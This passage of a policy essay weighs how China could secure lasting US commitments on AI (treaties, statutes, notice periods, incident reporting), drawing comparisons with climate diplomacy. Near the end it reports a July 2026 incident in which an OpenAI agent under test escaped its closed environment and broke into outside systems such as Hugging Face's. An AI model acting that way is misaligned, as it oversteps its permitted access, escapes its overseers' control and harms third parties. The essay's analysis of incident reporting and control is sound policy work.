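Hao was right about cooperation between the governments. In November 2021, at the UN conference in Glasgow, the United States and China agreed to set up a working group on climate action that would meet regularly. China broke off climate talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, before the group had started work. The two sides revived it in the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, and it held several meetings in 2024. There is no public record of a meeting since Trump returned to office. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to produce more oil products, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

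Other parts of the statements lasted because China could carry them out alone. In Glasgow it had promised a national plan to control methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and it published one in 2023. At Sunnylands both countries said their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had covered mainly carbon dioxide. Its 2035 target has the broader coverage, even though the Biden administration, which had asked for it, had left office. The UN conference a month after Sunnylands encouraged every country to do the same, so the change cannot be attributed to the bilateral statement alone.

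### Clean energy pays at home

China did not cut back its climate efforts when the United States left the Paris Agreement, because much of what it does for the climate is profitable for other reasons. Otherwise, in theory, the departure of its largest partner would have given China a reason to leave too, since a country bears the cost of reducing its own emissions while the whole world shares the benefit.

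By 2024 clean-energy industries made up about a tenth of the Chinese economy. In Xinhua's *Global climate governance faces "defining test," says UN climate chief* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, calls clean energy "a major driver of jobs" in China and says that investment there has almost doubled since the Paris Agreement. Stiell was writing to China's state news agency and had reason to be generous, but few people dispute the point. Electric cars also reduce China's need for imported oil, which mattered a great deal once the Iran war disrupted supplies, and cleaner power means less smog in Chinese cities.

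US membership of the Paris Agreement made little difference to any of this. Biden rejoined the agreement but still put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. In the earlier calculation, most of China's gains from its climate policy do not depend on $q$, the chance that a new president keeps the agreement.

China has been much slower to act on coal, which supports the same explanation. A province that gives up a new coal plant loses jobs and reserve power, while the climate benefit goes mostly to people outside China.

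### AI measures that pay alone and AI measures that need a partner

Testing Chinese models for dangerous abilities is the AI measure most like building solar farms, because it makes China safer whether or not Washington takes part. Protecting models from theft, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and making sure operators can shut a system down also make China safer either way.

The comparison with climate is limited because competition works differently in AI. Competition in solar panels and electric cars gives Chinese companies a reason to build more of them, which helps the climate, but competition in AI gives companies a reason to release models sooner. A week of testing does a developer little harm, while holding a model back for three months as American companies release theirs could lose it customers and prestige. Chinese developers therefore have reason to do some testing whatever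 the Americans do, but they are likely to test longer and more strictly only if the Americans do too.

A limit on computing power requires both countries to take part from the start. If the United States dropped the limit and China kept it, China would fall behind and still be exposed to an accident with an American system. Coal is the closest climate parallel, and it is not an encouraging one.

China gains nothing from inspections unless Americans accept them too. The Paris Agreement requires nothing so intrusive. Its members report their own emissions, and when the United States failed to report last year, outside researchers could still estimate its carbon dioxide emissions closely from energy statistics. They have much less information about what an AI company is training.

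The channel for AI incidents also needs US participation, though it requires little of China. The climate working group lapsed when a US administration lost interest, and a later one could restart it. The same could happen to the AI channel.

A four-year gap in US commitments may do more harm in AI than in climate. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so countries can make up some of the time lost to one presidency, though at a higher cost. In AI, four years is roughly the entire time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

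## Whether an AI pledge can be made to survive an election

If four lost years could do so much harm in AI, Beijing has good reason to ask for a pledge that the next president cannot easily drop, and a treaty is the obvious choice.

### How long each legal form lasts

Treaties seem to last longer than other American agreements. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared in the State Department's official list, *Treaties in Force*, from 1982 to 2012. The study used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement on the list one year would be gone the next. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and how divided the government was.

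Nyarko thinks the political effort involved explains the difference. A president has to put time and favours into winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and will usually do so only for a promise that matters. Other governments can take that effort as a sign of commitment.

Treaties also outlast agreements that Congress approves by an ordinary majority in each house, according to Cambridge University Press's summary, *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way in 1993. An AI agreement might have to take the same route, because the Democrats who take over Congress in January will be well short of the 67 senators a treaty needs.

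Two other scholars doubt that the study measures reliability at all. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have walked out, the other side may have left, or both may have agreed on something better. NAFTA dropped off the list in 2020 because an updated version replaced it. An agreement that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

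Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that governments make many agreements short on purpose. The United States made four food-aid deals with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Each expiry would look like a failure by Nyarko's measure, even though the cooperation continued. In a random sample of 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. This difference could account for much of Nyarko's result.

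Presidents may also choose the treaty route for agreements that are already popular. If so, these agreements last because they are popular, and the Senate vote adds little. Beijing would also learn more about the Senate than about the next president from a Senate fight, since about two-thirds of the senators who voted in 2027 would have terms running past January 2029.

Foreign governments have rarely insisted on a treaty. Swaine finds that American senators made that demand for the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty of 1979, which scholars often cite as a case in which Moscow did. In 2002, Russia wanted a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, and senators again wanted it to be a treaty.

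### Treaties that presidents ended alone

The Senate approved all three of the treaties below, and a president later ended each one without asking it again.

| Treaty | In force | President who ended it | New presidents who had kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | 1955–1980 | Carter | 4 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush | 5 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Trump | 4 |

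The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the INF Treaty banned both countries' land-based medium-range missiles. When members of Congress sued Bush over the ABM Treaty, a federal court dismissed the case, much as the Supreme Court had dismissed Goldwater's suit over Taiwan.

Although the treaties had little legal protection, new presidents kept them on thirteen of the sixteen occasions when they inherited one, or 81%. The rate for all treaties is probably higher, because this sample includes only treaties that a president eventually ended. By contrast, the first new president to inherit the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement left both. Support in Congress may explain the difference better than legal form does. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and Obama could not have found 67 votes for either of his agreements.

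Beijing wanted the Taiwan treaty to end but objected when Washington left the other two. Washington left the INF Treaty partly because of China's missiles. Trump accused Russia of cheating, and he also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. A future president could likewise leave an AI treaty with China because of something a third country had done.

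The ABM Treaty was almost thirty years old before a president decided it stood in the way of new technology. An AI treaty with technical limits could reach that point within one presidential term.

### A law passed by Congress

A statute would be harder for the next president to undo, and Congress has more AI bills to choose from than ever. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that members of Congress put forward or revised in the week of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

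- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve.
- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.

These bills regulate American companies and would not commit Washington to anything towards China, but they could still meet a Chinese demand. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster wrote that the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The broadcaster asked for outside audits, which Illinois will require for the most advanced models from January 2028. No president can revoke a state law, though Congress could override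 it.

None of the three bills will pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to introduce all three in the next one. The new Democratic majorities make a vote more likely, but Trump could veto any bill that passes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the full House.

Republican support would matter most after 2028, and so far there is little. Only the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, has a Republican backer. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, led the FRONTIER Act when it began in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is still talking to him.

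The SAFE AI Act's timetable is also awkward, because most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in July 2027, those provisions would take effect in January 2029, and the next president's appointees would be the first to enforce them.

Beijing has seen a president decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring China's ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that pause for months. The pause benefited China, but a president could also decline to enforce an AI safety law.

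Congress has also passed lasting laws that restrict cooperation with China. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, and it renewed the ban under Obama, Trump and Biden. Laws can outlast presidents, but Beijing has seen this happen more often with restrictions than with promises.

### Limits on the power to withdraw

Congress could instead let the president make the agreement but pass a law making it harder to quit. In December 2023 it passed such a law for NATO, which bars a president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, and cuts off money for an unauthorised withdrawal. Marco Rubio, later Trump's Secretary of State, was one of its sponsors.

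Nobody has tested the NATO law in court, and an earlier, milder limit failed. Congress had required the president to notify it 120 days before announcing any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. Trump announced the withdrawal in May 2020 without that notice, and his Justice Department then argued that Congress had no power to require it.

Even if a limit on withdrawal held up in court, it would only keep the United States formally in the agreement. A president who could not leave an AI incident channel could still tell officials to stop answering it. Congress protected NATO because the alliance had strong support in both parties. An agreement with China has little such support, and one with enough to get that protection would probably survive without it.

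### Short terms and ways out

Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a promise more believable. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares permanently, while African producers, whose output was growing, wanted room to expand. A fixed term settled the dispute because every country could accept its quota for a few years and then bargain again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

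A permanent limit on AI would lock in the American lead, while one that expired after five years would let China renegotiate once it had caught up. A short term could therefore ease China's fear of being stuck in second place.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out exit terms for a much more ambitious deal, in which NATO members and China would cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI model. The deal would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the deal by two years or let it expire.

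A member could leave early only because of extraordinary events, and only after four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau had studied. Finke chose it in case a country that had not signed obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and began building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond by then.

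A four-month notice period would give China little protection against a new American president. If the president gave notice on inauguration day, the United States would be out of the pledge by late May 2029. A year's notice would keep it in until January 2030, but would also keep both countries bound if a third raced ahead. A notice period also preserves only the legal duty. Trump stopped working towards the American target under the Paris Agreement more than three years before the US exit took effect.

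Requiring a country to cite extraordinary events before it withdraws is an even weaker safeguard. The ABM Treaty had this requirement, and Bush met it by citing terrorists and hostile states with missiles. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. No outside judge decides such questions, so a president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could cite almost any impressive new Chinese model.

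If outsiders posed no threat, Finke would prefer an agreement that no party could leave early. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships and bound its members until the end of 1936. The United States kept to it under four presidents, until Japan pulled out at the first opportunity.

The expiry date needs as much care as the notice period. The next president could end an AI agreement that expired in January 2029 by doing nothing, but would have to announce and defend a withdrawal from one that ran to 2032. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Obama signed with Russia in 2010, had a ten-year term. Trump called it one-sided but neither withdrew from it nor extended it in his four years, and Biden extended it days before it was due to expire.

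Whatever length of agreement they choose, the two governments can stage their concessions so that neither gives much more than it has received. They could exchange their methods for testing models on the same day, and each could check what it had received before taking the next step. If Washington stopped, China would lose at most one step's worth of effort. But some concessions, such as revealing how a model's defences fail, cannot be divided into steps.

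### More members

Finke's design would also bring in more countries, which could carry on if the United States left but for many purposes could not replace it. Almost all of the most capable models outside China are American, so the other members would have few incidents of their own to report and no say over American training runs. Trump has also rejected global rules on AI, and years of negotiation with dozens of governments could use up the time left before 2029.

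Companies might be more useful members than small countries. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported before the September talks that Washington had floated a plan for American and Chinese AI companies to police themselves and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. Engineers at OpenAI and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, would keep their jobs when a president left. The centre considers self-policing inadequate because recent incidents have been so serious. Beijing could also object that American companies need their government's tolerance to talk to Chinese rivals, and that a new president could withdraw it overnight.

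### Verification and restraint

Inspectors or monitoring devices would let each side detect secret cheating by the other, but American presidents who left agreements have mostly done so openly. The Iran deal had some of the most intrusive inspections ever negotiated, and Trump still withdrew from it.

Verification would help China in a narrower way. If American officials quietly stopped complying in 2029, monitoring could reveal it within weeks, and China could stop too. But a system that let American experts inspect Chinese data centres would also teach them about those facilities, which would increase the damage to China from a later American withdrawal.

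Some researchers have looked for promises that would hold whatever a later president wanted. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might otherwise attack first.

One method is to attach a penalty to breaking the pledge, for instance by announcing it so publicly that going back on it would be embarrassing. Patell and Guest argue that penalties that seem large now might look trivial to a country whose AI had given it overwhelming power. They also note that theories of signalling usually assume a government's intentions stay the same, but the people in charge change. They call this the "type shift" problem, and an election is its clearest example. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise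 to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

The other method is to limit a later government's ability to break the promise. Finke mentions proposals in which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Such a system would outlast an election. But it would let Beijing shut down American data centres, and it is hard to imagine either party in Congress accepting that, or the Chinese Communist Party giving Washington the same power over Chinese ones.

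Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme situations. A rival that is unsure whether America will ever gain such power needs less reassurance, and the promise need only last until the rival expects to have caught up. For China, which is months behind the American frontier, a promise that held for several years might be enough.

### A duty to report serious AI incidents

The incident channel from the September summit could grow into a firmer promise that requires each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents, which neither has to do now. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical one-sentence texts on the channel. In November, Bessent described a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

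An incident in July shows what such a duty would have to cover. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have spent those five days not knowing whether the American government had attacked it.

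The two governments could write the duty in several ways, and a withdrawal in 2029 would cost China very different amounts.

| Version | What China gives | What China keeps if Washington leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts whenever a government chooses | Almost nothing | Any warnings it has received |
| Full technical files, with China reporting first | Details of how its models fail | Little, while Washington keeps the files |
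| Short reports from both sides on a fixed schedule | Basic facts about each incident | Past reports and tested contacts |
| Short scheduled reports, shared with other countries and backed by a reporting law in each | The same facts, plus the cost of running the system at home | Its own reporting system and other members' warnings |

China would be worst off sharing the full technical files, because it could not take them back. Voluntary alerts carry almost no risk but involve very little commitment. Hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record, as the Center for American Progress acknowledges. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US Defense Secretary.

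Short scheduled reports would make a better agreement. They could cover what the system did, whom it might affect and how to stop it, but not how the developer built it. If both governments also had to report every month, even when nothing had happened, a missing US report would show China within weeks that Washington had lost interest. China could then stop reporting too, having disclosed little.

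The version backed by laws would leave China with the most if a president closed the channel in 2029. Chinese developers would keep reporting to their own government, which makes China safer whether or not Washington takes part. American developers would also have to keep reporting, either to a federal agency under a law like the original FRONTIER Act or to a state. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. American officials would therefore still learn about incidents, and a later president could resume passing the reports to Beijing without building a new system.

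The two sides could set this up as an executive agreement that runs to 2032 and requires a year's notice to withdraw. They could start before the laws pass by sharing what their companies already report. A Senate-approved treaty would add some political weight, but the Senate might not vote before 2029, and a president could still give notice of withdrawal alone.

China would still lose the direct American warnings, which no other member could supply. The loss would matter less when China could learn of an incident elsewhere. In July, the victim and the developer both disclosed the break-in publicly, so Beijing could have read about it without any channel, though only after several days. The loss would matter most when an American model had escaped and the company had so far told only the government.
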